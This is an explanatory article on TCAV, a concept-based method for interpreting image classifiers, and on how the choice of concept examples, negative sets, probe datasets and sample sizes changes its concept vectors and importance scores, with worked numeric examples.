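# How the choice of concept examples and probe dataset changes TCAV results

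## How TCAV turns a set of examples into an importance score

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) explains a trained neural network in terms of concepts that people use, such as colours, textures, objects or gender. For one concept and one class, it produces a number between 0 and 1. If the concept is "striped" and the class is "zebra", this number is the share of zebra pictures for which a small shift towards "striped" inside the network would raise the network's score for "zebra". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) introduced the method for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Researchers have since applied it to video, text and tables, and Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) describe it in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* as the basis of much later work on concept-based explanation.

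The usual alternative to TCAV was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most for the classification of a single picture. An analyst who wants to know about zebras in general has to look through many such maps and cannot ask about stripes in particular. In an experiment that Kim and colleagues ran with 50 participants, people using saliency maps correctly identified which of two concepts mattered more to a network only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. TCAV starts from the concept instead. The network needs no label for "striped" and no retraining. A person collects pictures that show stripes, and the contrast between these and some other pictures is the only definition of "striped" in the calculation.

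### Activations and the concept direction

An image classifier passes a picture through a sequence of layers. Each layer has many units, and each unit computes a number from the output of earlier layers. The numbers a layer produces for a picture are that layer's activations. Treating these m numbers as coordinates gives the picture a position in an m-dimensional space, the layer's activation space. Convolutional networks, the standard kind for images when TCAV appeared, arrange their activations in a grid of width w and height h with c channels at each position. TCAV flattens this grid into one vector with m = w × h × c entries.

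Choosing a layer l splits the network into two functions applied in sequence. The first, f_l, maps a picture x to its activations f_l(x) at that layer. The second, h_l, maps those activations to the network's output, and h_l,k is the output for class k. This class output is the logit, the raw score for a class such as "zebra" before the network converts its scores into probabilities.

The analyst now gathers a concept set of striped pictures and a negative set, usually random photographs, and runs both through f_l. The result is two clouds of points in activation space. A linear classifier then separates the clouds. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and answers "striped" if the total is positive:

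w · f_l(x) + b > 0

The points where the total is exactly zero form a flat boundary, called a hyperplane. The weight vector w is perpendicular, or normal, to this boundary and points toward the striped side. This vector is the concept activation vector (CAV), which Kim and colleagues scale to length 1.

The CAV is the normal to the boundary because a step in that direction raises the total faster than a step of the same length in any other direction. Moving a point parallel to the boundary leaves the total unchanged, so the point becomes neither more nor less striped by the classifier's measure. The CAV is therefore the direction of "more striped", but only by the measure of this classifier, which depends on whatever best separated these particular striped pictures from these particular random ones.

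Several methods can produce a CAV. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, the original code defaults to a linear support vector machine, a classifier that seeks the widest gap between the two groups, and also offers logistic regression, which fits a probability to each point. The difference-of-means CAV takes less computation because it needs no training. It subtracts the mean activation of the negative set from the mean activation of the concept set. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the vectors are very similar across methods.

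These classifiers seldom separate the pictures perfectly. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, put their typical accuracy at 80–95%. Another common measure is the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen striped picture a higher total than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance.

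A high AUC on pictures that the classifier did not train on indicates that the layer's activations carry information about stripes, but not whether the network uses that information to recognise zebras. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between concepts that a network encodes and concepts that it uses. The rest of the procedure addresses whether the network uses the concept.

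### Concept sensitivity and the TCAV score

Take a zebra photograph x and move its activations a tiny distance ε along the CAV v. The concept sensitivity is the rate at which the zebra logit changes:

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h_l,k(f_l(x) + εv) − h_l,k(f_l(x))] / ε = ∇h_l,k(f_l(x)) · v

The gradient, ∇h_l,k, lists how fast the logit rises as each activation increases on its own. The sensitivity is the dot product of the gradient and the CAV, v, calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. The examples affect the sensitivity only through v, because the gradient depends only on the network and the photograph.

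The TCAV score of a class is the share of its pictures with a positive sensitivity. If X_k is the set of pictures of class k, then

TCAV score = (number of x in X_k with S(x) > 0) / (number of x in X_k)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the layer has only two units and the CAV for "striped" is (0.8, 0.6). Five zebra photographs might give these values:

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | Concept sensitivity | Positive? |
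|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.28 | yes |
| B | (1.0, 1.0) | 1.40 | yes |
| C | (−0.3, 0.5) | 0.06 | yes |
| D | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.22 | yes |
| E | (−0.5, 0.1) | −0.34 | no |

Four of the five are positive, so the score is 0.8. A score near 1 means the concept pushes nearly all pictures of the class towards the class label, a score near 0 means it pushes nearly all of them away, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

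The score counts only the sign of each sensitivity, so photograph B contributes as much as photograph C, although B's sensitivity is more than twenty times larger. Kim and colleagues chose this measure because a share is easy to read, and they noted that one could use a measure that takes the size of the sensitivities into account. C's sensitivity is so close to zero that a small change in the CAV flips its sign and changes the score. If a different concept set had produced the CAV (0.96, 0.28), C's sensitivity would have been −0.15 and the score would have dropped to 0.6, with the other four signs unchanged.

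Cosine similarity measures how closely two such directions align. It is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The two CAVs in the example have a cosine similarity of 0.94, so they point in nearly the same direction. The score still changed by a fifth of its range because one photograph in five was borderline.

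The choice of layer also affects the score. If only linear operations separate the chosen layer from the logit, the gradient is the same for every picture. All sensitivities then have the same sign, so the score of a single CAV can only be 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues exclude such layers for this reason.

### The negative set and the significance test

The classifier learns to separate the striped pictures from a negative set, and the choice of negative set helps determine what the CAV means. Random photographs are the usual choice because they need no labeling. Kim and colleagues also proposed relative CAVs, which contrast one concept with related ones. For a relative "striped" CAV, the negative set consists of dotted and meshed textures, so the classifier must distinguish stripes from dots and meshes and cannot succeed by detecting texture in general. Many of the results in their paper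 come from relative CAVs, so their "striped" score for zebras is a comparison with other textures.

Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of negative set affected the CAVs they built for a network trained to recognise melanoma. The CAVs represented clinical features of skin lesions, with 70 images per concept. With random images as negatives, the classifiers reached only 50–65% accuracy. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature raised this to 60–75%, but concepts with opposite meanings then often had the most similar CAVs. The CAV for regular vascular structures had a cosine similarity of zero or less with every other concept except irregular vascular structures, where it was 0.11. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negative set caused this pattern, which was absent with random negatives. Many of the TCAV scores were similar with either negative set,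 but they declined to interpret them because they doubted that the CAVs represented the labelled concepts, even though the classifiers had become more accurate.

Any two sets of images yield a CAV, even two sets of random images, so a single TCAV score is weak evidence that a concept matters to the network. Wenkmann and Garreau point out that an analyst may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next from the same network and concept, because the random negative images changed.

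Kim and colleagues guard against this with a significance test. They train the classifier many times, typically 500, each time against a fresh batch of random negatives, and compute a TCAV score for each resulting CAV. A two-sided t-test then compares these scores with 0.5, the average expected from a direction with no consistent effect. A Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses halves the p-value threshold. If the test cannot rule out a mean of 0.5, they discard the concept for that class and layer. In one layer of GoogLeNet, a standard image classifier, the test removed "dotted", which had scored high for zebras. In every layer that passed, "striped" was the most important texture.

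Implementations of this procedure vary. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs per concept and compare their scores with those of CAVs trained to separate two sets of random images, using a significance threshold of 0.01. The sample call on Kim and colleagues' code page uses 2 random experiments, presumably to keep the demonstration quick.

Every CAV in the test uses the same concept set, and only the random set changes, as Nicolson and colleagues state explicitly. Wenkmann and Garreau use the same setup in their mathematical analysis, treating the concept examples as fixed points and the negatives as random draws. The test therefore shows whether a score holds up when the negatives change, but not whether it would hold up with different concept examples. If every picture in a concept set for stripes happened to show striped cloth, all 500 runs would use those pictures, and consistent scores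 would not be evidence that stripes rather than fabric produced them.

Many runs also make the test easy to pass. If 500 independent scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of their mean is about 0.0045, so a mean of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5. Such a result would be statistically significant but give almost no information about how the model classifies zebras.

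### Where the examples come from

Most analysts take their concept sets and negative sets from a probe dataset, a labelled collection that is typically not the data that trained the network. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) observe in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that the choice of probe dataset has depended almost entirely on which datasets have concept labels. The most common one is Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled in *Network Dissection* to find out which concepts individual units in a network respond to.

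Broden is a merger of older collections. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of the field, counts 63,305 images and 1,197 concept classes. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, dropped distinctions of position such as "left" and "front", and kept only labels with at least 10 images. The number of images behind a label differs enormously by type:

| Type of concept | Source | Average images per label |
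|---|---|---|
| Scene | ADE20k | 38 |
| Object | ADE20k, Pascal | 491 |
| Part of an object | ADE20k, Pascal | 854 |
| Material | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 |
| Texture | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 |
| Colour | generated automatically | 59,250 |

Three of the sources matter most for TCAV. ADE20k contains scenes in which annotators outlined objects and their parts, and Pascal is a smaller set of photographs with the same kind of outlines. The Describable Textures Dataset covers 47 textures, such as "striped", and gives each image a single label with no outlines. *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (2018) reports that Broden+, a cleaned-up version of Broden, has 22,210 images from ADE20k, 10,103 from Pascal, 5,640 from the textures dataset, and the rest from OpenSurfaces. Because ADE20k and Pascal label some of the same objects, an analyst can build a CAV for "dog" or "chair"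 from either.

Kim and colleagues did not want to tie users to any such collection. They regarded free choice of examples as a main advantage of the method, because explanations are then not limited to the network's own labels and training data. A user without machine learning training can define a concept with pictures they choose, look at the result and refine the set. For the class "dumbbell", they collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine, and TCAV scored "arms" as more important than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with earlier work in which images generated to excite a dumbbell unit showed an arm holding the weight. Elsewhere they used examples from ImageNet (a large set of labelled photographs), Broden and a collection of labelled faces. TCAV tied "red" to fire engines and "female" to aprons, although neither concept was among the classes the networks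 had learned to predict.

They also had evidence that the scores reflect how much a network relies on a concept. They wrote a caption into each picture in a training set of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, made four versions that differed in how often the caption was wrong, and trained a network on each. They then measured how much each network relied on the image by testing its accuracy on pictures without captions. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the image than on the caption, and the TCAV score for the image concept was high in all of them. For cucumbers, networks trained with more wrong captions relied more on the image, and their scores for the image concept were higher.

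That experiment used the same recipe for the concept examples with every network, so the differences between the scores can fairly be attributed to the networks. An analyst using TCAV usually has one network and a free choice of examples. Thirty pictures from a search engine are a small and haphazard sample of a concept, and Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ADE20k and Pascal can give very different directions for the same concept. A score of 0.8 for "striped" and "zebra" depends on both the network's gradients and a vector derived from the chosen pictures, and an analyst can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

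## How the content of the concept images shapes the concept direction

Because the example pictures alone define a CAV, anything they show besides the intended concept can shape it too. If most of the pictures collected for "striped" show animals, then fur and grass also distinguish them from random photographs, and the CAV points partly towards fur and grass. Analysts name a CAV after its concept set, but Nicolson and colleagues point out that this assumes the label completely and accurately describes what the vector encodes.

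### The intended concept and its side attributes

The difference-of-means CAV shows why the assumption fails, because one can write it out term by term. Suppose that a picture has certain attributes, such as stripes, fur or a grassy background, and that each attribute j shifts the layer's activations by a fixed vector d_j. The activations of a picture x are then

f_l(x) = a + Σ_j z_j(x) d_j

where a is the same for every picture, and z_j(x) is 1 if x has attribute j and 0 if it does not. Averaging over the concept set turns z_j into p_j, the share of concept pictures that have the attribute. Averaging over the negative set turns it into q_j, the share of negatives that have it. Subtracting one mean from the other cancels a and leaves

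v = (1 − q_c) d_c + Σ_(j≠c) (p_j − q_j) d_j

The first term is the intended concept c, which every concept picture shows, so p_c = 1. The sum contains the side attributes, each weighted by how much more often it occurs in the concept set than in the negative set. Larger sets reduce sampling noise but not these weights, so a thousand striped animals give fur the same weight as fifty do.

An attribute that is equally common in the concept images and the negatives does not contribute to the concept direction, even if every concept image shows it. An attribute that is rarer in the concept images than in the negatives contributes with a negative sign. If the intended concept is stripes, striped images among the negatives reduce its weight but leave the weights of side attributes unchanged, so the side attributes have more relative influence.

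Researchers can choose the concept images and the comparison images so that unwanted attributes cancel. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) does this for animals by comparing 60 photographs of one animal with 60 photographs of ten other animals. For a pattern or an art style, it compares generated images of 48 everyday objects in that style with generated plain photographs of the same objects, so the remaining difference is mostly the style. When the intended concept is itself a confounder, such as a watermark that accompanies one class, the features of that class are the unwanted attributes. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) therefore recommends taking all the pictures, with and without the confounder, from a single class.

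The formula assumes that shifts add up. Real layers are not exactly additive, and fur and stripes together may produce activations that neither produces alone. This joint effect also enters the CAV of a set of striped animals. A trained linear classifier departs further from the formula, because it weights each attribute by how useful it is for separating the two sets, not by its frequency. It may give fur little weight if stripes alone separate the pictures well. It may also pick up distractor components, which come from noise and unrelated features, as Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*. They prefer a pattern CAV, which for two groups of pictures has the same direction as the difference of means.

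### How fur can reverse a score for stripes

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the layer has three perpendicular axes, one each for stripes, fur and grass. Stripes shift the activations by one unit, which sets the scale for all three axes. Fur shifts them by two units and grass by one.

Suppose one analyst collects a concept set of striped textiles. Fur and grass are as rare in these pictures as in the negatives, so the offset between the two means is (1, 0, 0). Another analyst collects striped animals. Fur appears in 80% of these pictures and 5% of the negatives, which gives a fur offset of 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. Grass appears in 60% and 10%, which gives 0.5, so the full offset is (1, 1.5, 0.5). Both sets consist entirely of striped things, but the cosine similarity between the two CAVs is only 0.53.

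Both analysts now test the class "pedestrian crossing". The gradient of its score is (0.5, −0.6, 0), so stripes raise the score, fur lowers it, and grass has no effect.

| Concept set | Contribution of stripes | Contribution of fur | Contribution of grass | Concept sensitivity | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped textiles | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Striped animals | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |

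If every picture of a crossing has this gradient, the TCAV score is 1 with the textile set and 0 with the animal set. An analyst using the textile set would report that stripes push every crossing towards its label, and one using the animal set would report that they push it away. Scaling the CAVs to length 1 changes the size of the sensitivities but not their signs.

Stripes contribute 0.5 in both rows, so the difference between the rows comes entirely from fur. Grass is also part of the animal CAV, but it has no effect here because the gradient for crossings has no grass component. A side attribute distorts a score only if the gradient for the class has a component along that attribute.

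The sign flips when the fur offset exceeds 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. This happens when fur is about 42 percentage points more common in the concept set than in the negative set. The TCAV score would be 1 at 40 points and 0 at 45. Gradients vary among real pictures of one class, so a real score would usually pass through values between 1 and 0.

Whether an analyst would notice a problem with the animal set also depends on the class. If the gradient for "zebra" were (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the sensitivities would be 0.5 with the textile set and 1.15 with the animal set. Both scores would be 1, so an analyst who checked the animal set on zebras would see nothing wrong.

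### Attributes that occur together

Nicolson and colleagues used a synthetic dataset called Elements to test how much CAVs mix concepts. Each image contains four objects, each with a colour, a shape and a texture. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles", so the researchers know which concepts each class depends on. In each concept image, all four objects show the concept, and their other properties vary as they do in the dataset.

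One network was trained on a version of the dataset in which all combinations were equally likely, and another on an altered version in which only triangles could be red, so every object in the altered version's "red" concept set is a triangle. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association in the unaltered version and a small one in the altered version, presumably small because colour alone is enough to separate red objects from a random mixture. In an extreme version, where red and triangle always occurred together, the two CAVs were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for a single concept.

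The scores changed even with this small overlap. For the class "striped triangles", only "striped" and "triangle" scored high across several layers in the unaltered version. In the altered version, "red" scored high too. Nicolson and colleagues call this misleading. They think the network is unlikely to use red, because it made no errors on the 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles. The inference is plausible but not certain. Red guarantees a triangle in this dataset, so a network that used red as extra evidence for triangles could also make no errors. The network's training data changed along with the concept set, so the experiment does not show how much of the overlap comes from each.

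Side attributes in Elements can also have negative weights. A picture of four red objects contains no green or blue ones, while the random negatives contain many. Nicolson and colleagues found that the CAVs of mutually exclusive concepts often point in partly opposite directions, so the "red" CAV also encodes "not green" and "not blue". For k equally common and equally strong colours, the formula above gives a cosine similarity of −1/(k−1) between their CAVs, which is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. Consistent with this, Nicolson and colleagues found weaker negative similarities in a six-colour version of the dataset than in a three-colour one.

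Erogullari and colleagues controlled a side attribute more directly. They wrote a timestamp into some photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and placed a white box in 50% of the photographs with a timestamp and 10% of the others. By the formula, the box enters the "timestamp" CAV with a weight of 0.4. Heatmaps of the image regions that contribute to a picture's match with the CAV highlighted both the timestamp and the box.

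CelebA has many such correlations without any intervention. Beards and neckties often occur together because both are common in pictures of men. Erogullari and colleagues built a "necktie" CAV in a generative model that encodes a face and can redraw it from a changed code. Moving the code along this CAV added a necktie, but also moustaches and eyeglasses. They showed this on a handful of faces, which illustrates the effect but doesn't measure it. The result is still directly relevant to TCAV because concept sensitivity measures the effect of the same kind of movement over a tiny distance.

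Images chosen for everyday concepts also show things other than the concept. In a ResNet-50 image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, Nicolson and colleagues found that the concepts most similar to "sidewalk" were "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Hedges do not look much like sidewalks, but many of the hedge pictures in the probe dataset also showed a path or road.

Some of this mixing comes from the examples and some from the network, which may itself have learned to associate hedges with roads. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) separated the two for backgrounds in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*. They studied concept vectors that classify each position in a picture, for more than 50 concepts in seven networks. To vary the background, they pasted the labelled objects onto different scenes. The vectors often depended on the background, and some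 performed worse on road scenes. Training new vectors on objects with random backgrounds removed at least part of this dependence, which means that part came from the concept pictures. Any dependence that remains after this step suggests that the network itself links the concept to the background.

### Where the concept appears in the picture

Position can also be a side attribute. The activation grid of a convolutional layer roughly follows the layout of the picture, and flattening the grid preserves this layout. Stripes on the left therefore shift different entries of the activation vector than stripes on the right. If every concept picture has its stripes on the left, the CAV has large entries for the left side of the grid and small ones for the right.

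Nicolson and colleagues make this visible with the spatial norm. They fold the CAV back into its grid and take the length of the vector of channel values at each position:

N(i, j) = √( Σ_c v(i, j, c)² )

The concept sensitivity is the sum, over grid positions, of the dot product of the gradient and the CAV at each position. Positions where the CAV's spatial norm is near zero contribute almost nothing, however strongly the class depends on the activations there. Averaging the CAV over channels would be a worse guide to how much a position can contribute, because large positive and negative entries could cancel in the average and still affect the sensitivity.

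They used Elements to make concept sets in which objects with a given concept appeared only on the left or only on the right. They could not move the objects in ImageNet photographs, so they greyed out either the middle or the edges. With unrestricted sets, the spatial norms averaged over many CAVs were uniform. With restricted sets, the norms were high roughly where the concept had appeared and near zero elsewhere. Individual CAVs from an unrestricted set of striped images also had uneven patterns, but these varied with the random negative examples and cancelled out in the average.

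To test whether position affects TCAV scores, they trained a network on a version of Elements with classes that depend on location, such as "striped triangles on the left". The scores for this class were high for "striped" and "triangle" when the concept images showed them in any position, and also for "striped left" and "triangle left". The scores for "striped right" and "triangle right" often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs. An analyst whose striped images all had the stripes on the right might therefore wrongly conclude that stripes do not matter to this class.

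For some ImageNet classes, such as "anemone fish", scores from complementary sets fell on opposite sides of the random baseline for at least one concept. The effect may depend on the architecture, because in preliminary tests on a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, the scores for left and right still differed, but much less than in a ResNet-50.

Nicolson and colleagues restricted these sets on purpose, but a set can also have a positional bias by accident. In their melanoma study, some skin photographs had dark borders, which could mislead the network. The CAV for "dark borders" had high spatial norms mainly at the top of the picture. When they flipped the concept pictures at random, horizontally and vertically, and trained new CAVs, classifier accuracy rose and more TCAV scores became significant, which suggests that the original pictures had a positional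 bias. The norms became only slightly more even, so part of the asymmetry seems to lie in the network.

### Finding side attributes by sorting pictures

Kim and colleagues proposed a simple way to look for such biases. They take pictures that weren't used to build the CAV and sort them by the cosine similarity between each picture's activations and the CAV. They built a CAV for "CEO" from ImageNet pictures and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, which may reflect the suits and ties that a CEO might wear. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a CAV for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing neckties.

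Because none of the sorted pictures show CEOs, their ranking shows which other attributes the CAV contains. To check a "striped" CAV for fur, an analyst could similarly sort pictures without stripes and see whether animals come first. Kim and colleagues offered the pinstripes both as a sign that the CAV reflects its concept and as a way to reveal bias in the example images. Which reading a viewer chooses depends on whether they regard suits as part of what "CEO" means. Kim and colleagues show only a few top-ranked and bottom-ranked pictures, which may not represent the many in between.

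Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) turned the same idea into a measurement in *Probing the Probes*, using a ResNet-50 and 148 object concepts from Broden. For each concept, they trained an ordinary classifier on 50 pictures that contained the object and 50 that did not, then ran it on further pictures without the object. They kept 50 that it wrongly accepted, such as pictures without a horse that it classified as horse pictures. They then trained a new classifier with these false positives as its concept set.

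The new classifiers were trained on images that did not show the concept, but they detected it in held-out pictures with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifiers. Chance was 50%. The CAVs of the new and ordinary classifiers had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the CAVs of "sink" and "toilet", which occur in similar rooms.

The similarity of 0.62 probably overstates the share of side attributes in an ordinary CAV. The ordinary classifier selected the false positives, so they resemble its CAV, and both classifiers use the same negatives, which adds to the similarity. The accuracy is stronger evidence because the researchers measured it on separate pictures. It shows that attributes that accompany an object distinguish the two groups nearly as well as the object itself does. A classifier with 81% accuracy may have learned the object,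 its usual surroundings or a mixture of the two.

### One concept from several sources

Analysts get their concept images from texture collections, photographs of objects, search engines and, increasingly, image generators. Images from the same source tend to have similar framing, lighting and backgrounds, and the concept direction can encode these features along with the concept when the negative images don't share them.

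In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) compared real and generated pictures for 41 concepts. The 50 to 120 real pictures per concept came from the Describable Textures Dataset, a collection of material photographs, ImageNet and search engines. Three image generators, Flux 1.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-Image-1, each produced 200 pictures per concept from a fixed prompt template filled in with the concept's name. The researchers built difference-of-means CAVs in four image classifiers.

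In the main comparison, the average cosine similarity between CAVs from real and generated images of the same concept was 0.54 for Flux and GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion. Differences in position cannot explain much of this result, because each channel was averaged over all positions before the CAV was computed. The similarity varied widely by concept. For "cloister" it was 0.89 with Stable Diffusion and 0.39 with GPT-Image-1, and for "cast iron" it was between 0.16 and 0.31 with all three. The "cast iron" prompt was the one for objects, which asks for a thing "shown clearly in action and in its natural setting", so the generators may have shown the metal in a kitchen.

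The generated pictures were also more alike than the real ones. When Astolfi and colleagues split a concept set into two random halves and built a CAV from each, the two CAVs agreed more closely for generated pictures than for real ones at every set size. A set of generated pictures can therefore give a very stable CAV that is still far from the CAV of real photographs. Stability across subsets does not reveal a side attribute that nearly every picture shares, such as a recurring style.

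The effect on TCAV scores depended on the concept. These are the results for the class "leopard", averaged over four networks and two layers in each, with standard CAVs that keep the position:

| Source of the concept pictures | "Leopard print": similarity to real CAV | "Leopard print": TCAV score | "Feline": similarity to real CAV | "Feline": TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 0.98 | – | 0.97 |
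| GPT-Image-1 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Flux 1.1 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.95 |

For "leopard print", the score fell as the generated CAV moved away from the real one. For "feline", the CAVs also differed a great deal, but the scores hardly changed. Most things that appear with cats in pictures, such as fur and whiskers, probably count in favour of "leopard", so a different mixture of them does not change the sign of the directional derivative. Leopard print also appears on fabric, which probably does not count in favour of "leopard". For "woven" and the class "overskirt", the score was 0.05 with real pictures and with Stable Diffusion, but 0.63 with Flux and 0.61 with GPT-Image-1.

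Concept images from real sources also gave conflicting results. For the class "dalmatian", the researchers tested "dotted" with 120 pictures from the Describable Textures Dataset and "spotted" with 100 pictures from search engines. The average TCAV score was 0.17 for "dotted" and 0.94 for "spotted". The two words are not exact synonyms, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the image source from the effect of the word. Still, an analyst who wanted to know whether the model relies on spots to recognize dalmatians could reasonably have chosen either set, and the two sets would have led to opposite conclusions.

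### Wrong direction or wrong label

A CAV that includes side attributes is still computed correctly. Kim and colleagues define a concept by its examples, so the animal CAV in the invented example is exactly right for the pictures that produced it. Moving a pedestrian crossing towards striped animals does lower its class score. The mistake is calling the direction "striped", because the result is only true of the network if the direction is labelled "striped animal".

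Correcting the label makes the statement true but doesn't answer the analyst's original question about stripes. The sensitivity of −0.4 is the sum of 0.5 from stripes and −0.9 from fur, and the analyst can't recover the 0.5 from the total. Answering the question requires a set of images of striped things without fur.

To choose a new label, the analyst also has to know what else is in the set. Fur and grass are easy to see if someone looks for them, but the style of an image generator or a tendency for dark borders to appear at the top of the picture is much harder to notice, and some side attributes may have no name. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that people who supply the concept are prone to confirmation bias. They observe that researchers scrutinise CAVs from automatic concept discovery methods, because someone has to work out what those CAVs represent, but rarely question CAVs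 that come with a label.

An attribute that appears incidental to a concept is sometimes part of it. Making an object redder does make it less green, so the negative weight on green in a "red" CAV seems legitimate. Nicolson and colleagues give the example of the sky, which is so often blue that it would be odd to treat "sky" and "blue" as independent. Erogullari and colleagues retrained the CelebA CAVs to be nearly perpendicular to one another, then measured how well each still ranked faces with its attribute above faces without it. The average AUC changed little, but "pale skin" improved and "young" lost the most. Some of the overlap between "young" and other attributes evidently helped the CAV recognise the concept, but measurements on the network can't determine whether that overlap is part of what "young" means.

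The mixing can come from the concept images or from the network. If it comes from the images, a different concept set will change the direction. A claim about "stripes" that holds for striped animals but not striped textiles is therefore not about stripes in general. If the mixing comes from the network, better images may not separate the concepts. This may happen with red and triangles if they always occur together in the training data. A high score for "red" would then mean that the network does not distinguish red things from triangles at that layer, which may be more useful to the analyst than the answer they were looking for.

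## How many concept examples are enough

An analyst who collects 30 striped pictures can get a misleading concept direction for two reasons. The pictures may differ by chance from the other striped pictures in the same source, for instance by including more shirts. This sampling noise shrinks as the analyst adds pictures. The source itself may also be unrepresentative, as in the earlier example of striped animals, and adding more pictures from it does not correct that.

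### Sampling noise in a concept direction

For a difference-of-means CAV, one can calculate how much sampling noise to expect. Suppose an analyst draws M concept pictures at random from one source and N negatives at random from another. Across the whole concept source, the activations at the chosen layer have a mean μ_C and a covariance matrix Σ_C, which records how much each unit varies and how the units vary together. The negative source has a mean μ_N and a covariance matrix Σ_N. The CAV is then

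v = δ + e, with δ = μ_C − μ_N

The vector δ is the direction that unlimited pictures from both sources would give, and e is the error from having only M concept pictures and N negatives. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) showed in *Concept Activation Vectors* that the CAV equals δ on average. Its covariance is Σ_C/M + Σ_N/N, because averaging M independent pictures divides their covariance by M, and the same holds for the N negatives. The expected squared length of e is the trace (tr) of this covariance, which is the sum of the CAV's variances over all units.

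Now let a second analyst draw fresh pictures from the same two sources and obtain v′ = δ + e′. The dot product of the two CAVs is

v · v′ = |δ|² + δ · e′ + δ · e + e · e′

The two errors are independent and average zero, so only |δ|² remains in expectation. The squared length of each CAV averages |δ|² plus the expected squared length of its error. Dividing one by the other gives the expected cosine similarity:

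cos(v, v′) ≈ |δ|² / (|δ|² + tr Σ_C/M + tr Σ_N/N)

The formula is approximate because the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. The difference is small when the noise is spread across many units, because the CAVs then have nearly the same length.

In the formula, |δ|² is the squared distance between the two means, so it is large when the layer separates the concept clearly from the negatives. The trace tr Σ_C is the total spread of the concept pictures around their mean, and tr Σ_N is the same for the negatives. Both traces sum over every unit in the layer, and a layer with a 14 × 14 grid and 1,024 channels, as in ResNet-50, has 200,704 units.

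In an invented example, |δ|² = 4, both traces equal 200, M = 30 and N = 300. The concept pictures contribute 200/30 = 6.67 to the noise and the negatives contribute 200/300 = 0.67. The expected similarity is 4/11.33, or about 0.35, so two analysts who followed the same recipe with the same sources would get quite different directions. Unlimited negatives would raise the similarity only to 0.375, because nearly all of the noise comes from the 30 concept pictures.

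With unlimited negatives, the formula simplifies to M/(M + r), where r = tr Σ_C/|δ|². Here r is 50, so 50 concept pictures give a similarity of 0.5 and 450 give 0.9. The number of pictures needed for a given similarity depends on the concept and layer, because r is larger when the concept pictures vary more or the layer separates them poorly from the negatives.

An analyst can estimate all of these quantities from the activations. The traces are the summed variances of the units within each set. The squared length of the CAV overstates |δ|² because it includes the noise. In the example, it averages 11.33, nearly three times the true value. To estimate |δ|², the analyst has to subtract the estimated noise from the squared length.

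### What the usual reruns measure

In the usual TCAV reruns, which redraw only the negatives, all the CAVs share the same error from the concept pictures, and this shared error counts as agreement. The expected similarity becomes

cos ≈ (|δ|² + tr Σ_C/M) / (|δ|² + tr Σ_C/M + tr Σ_N/N)

In the example this is 10.67/11.33, or about 0.94, compared with 0.35 for two entirely fresh draws. The negatives contribute 0.67 of the total variance of 7.33, so the reruns show one eleventh of it.

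Published concept sets are mostly of a size where this difference matters. Kim and colleagues used 30 search-engine pictures per concept in one experiment, and Nicolson and colleagues used 70 per concept in their melanoma study. Wenkmann and Garreau put a typical Broden concept at about 50 examples, although the number varies enormously between types of label. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, used 100 to 300. Applying the invented values of |δ|² and the traces to these set sizes, with N = 300 throughout, gives the following similarities:

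| Concept pictures (M) | Where this size occurs | Both sets redrawn | Only negatives redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Search-engine pictures | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| 50 | Typical Broden concept | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 70 | Melanoma study | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| 100 | Lower end in Pfau and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 300 | Upper end in Pfau and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The two columns move in opposite directions. Reruns agree more when the concept set is smaller, because the chance features of a small set make up a larger part of every CAV. So high agreement between reruns is not evidence that the concept set is large enough.

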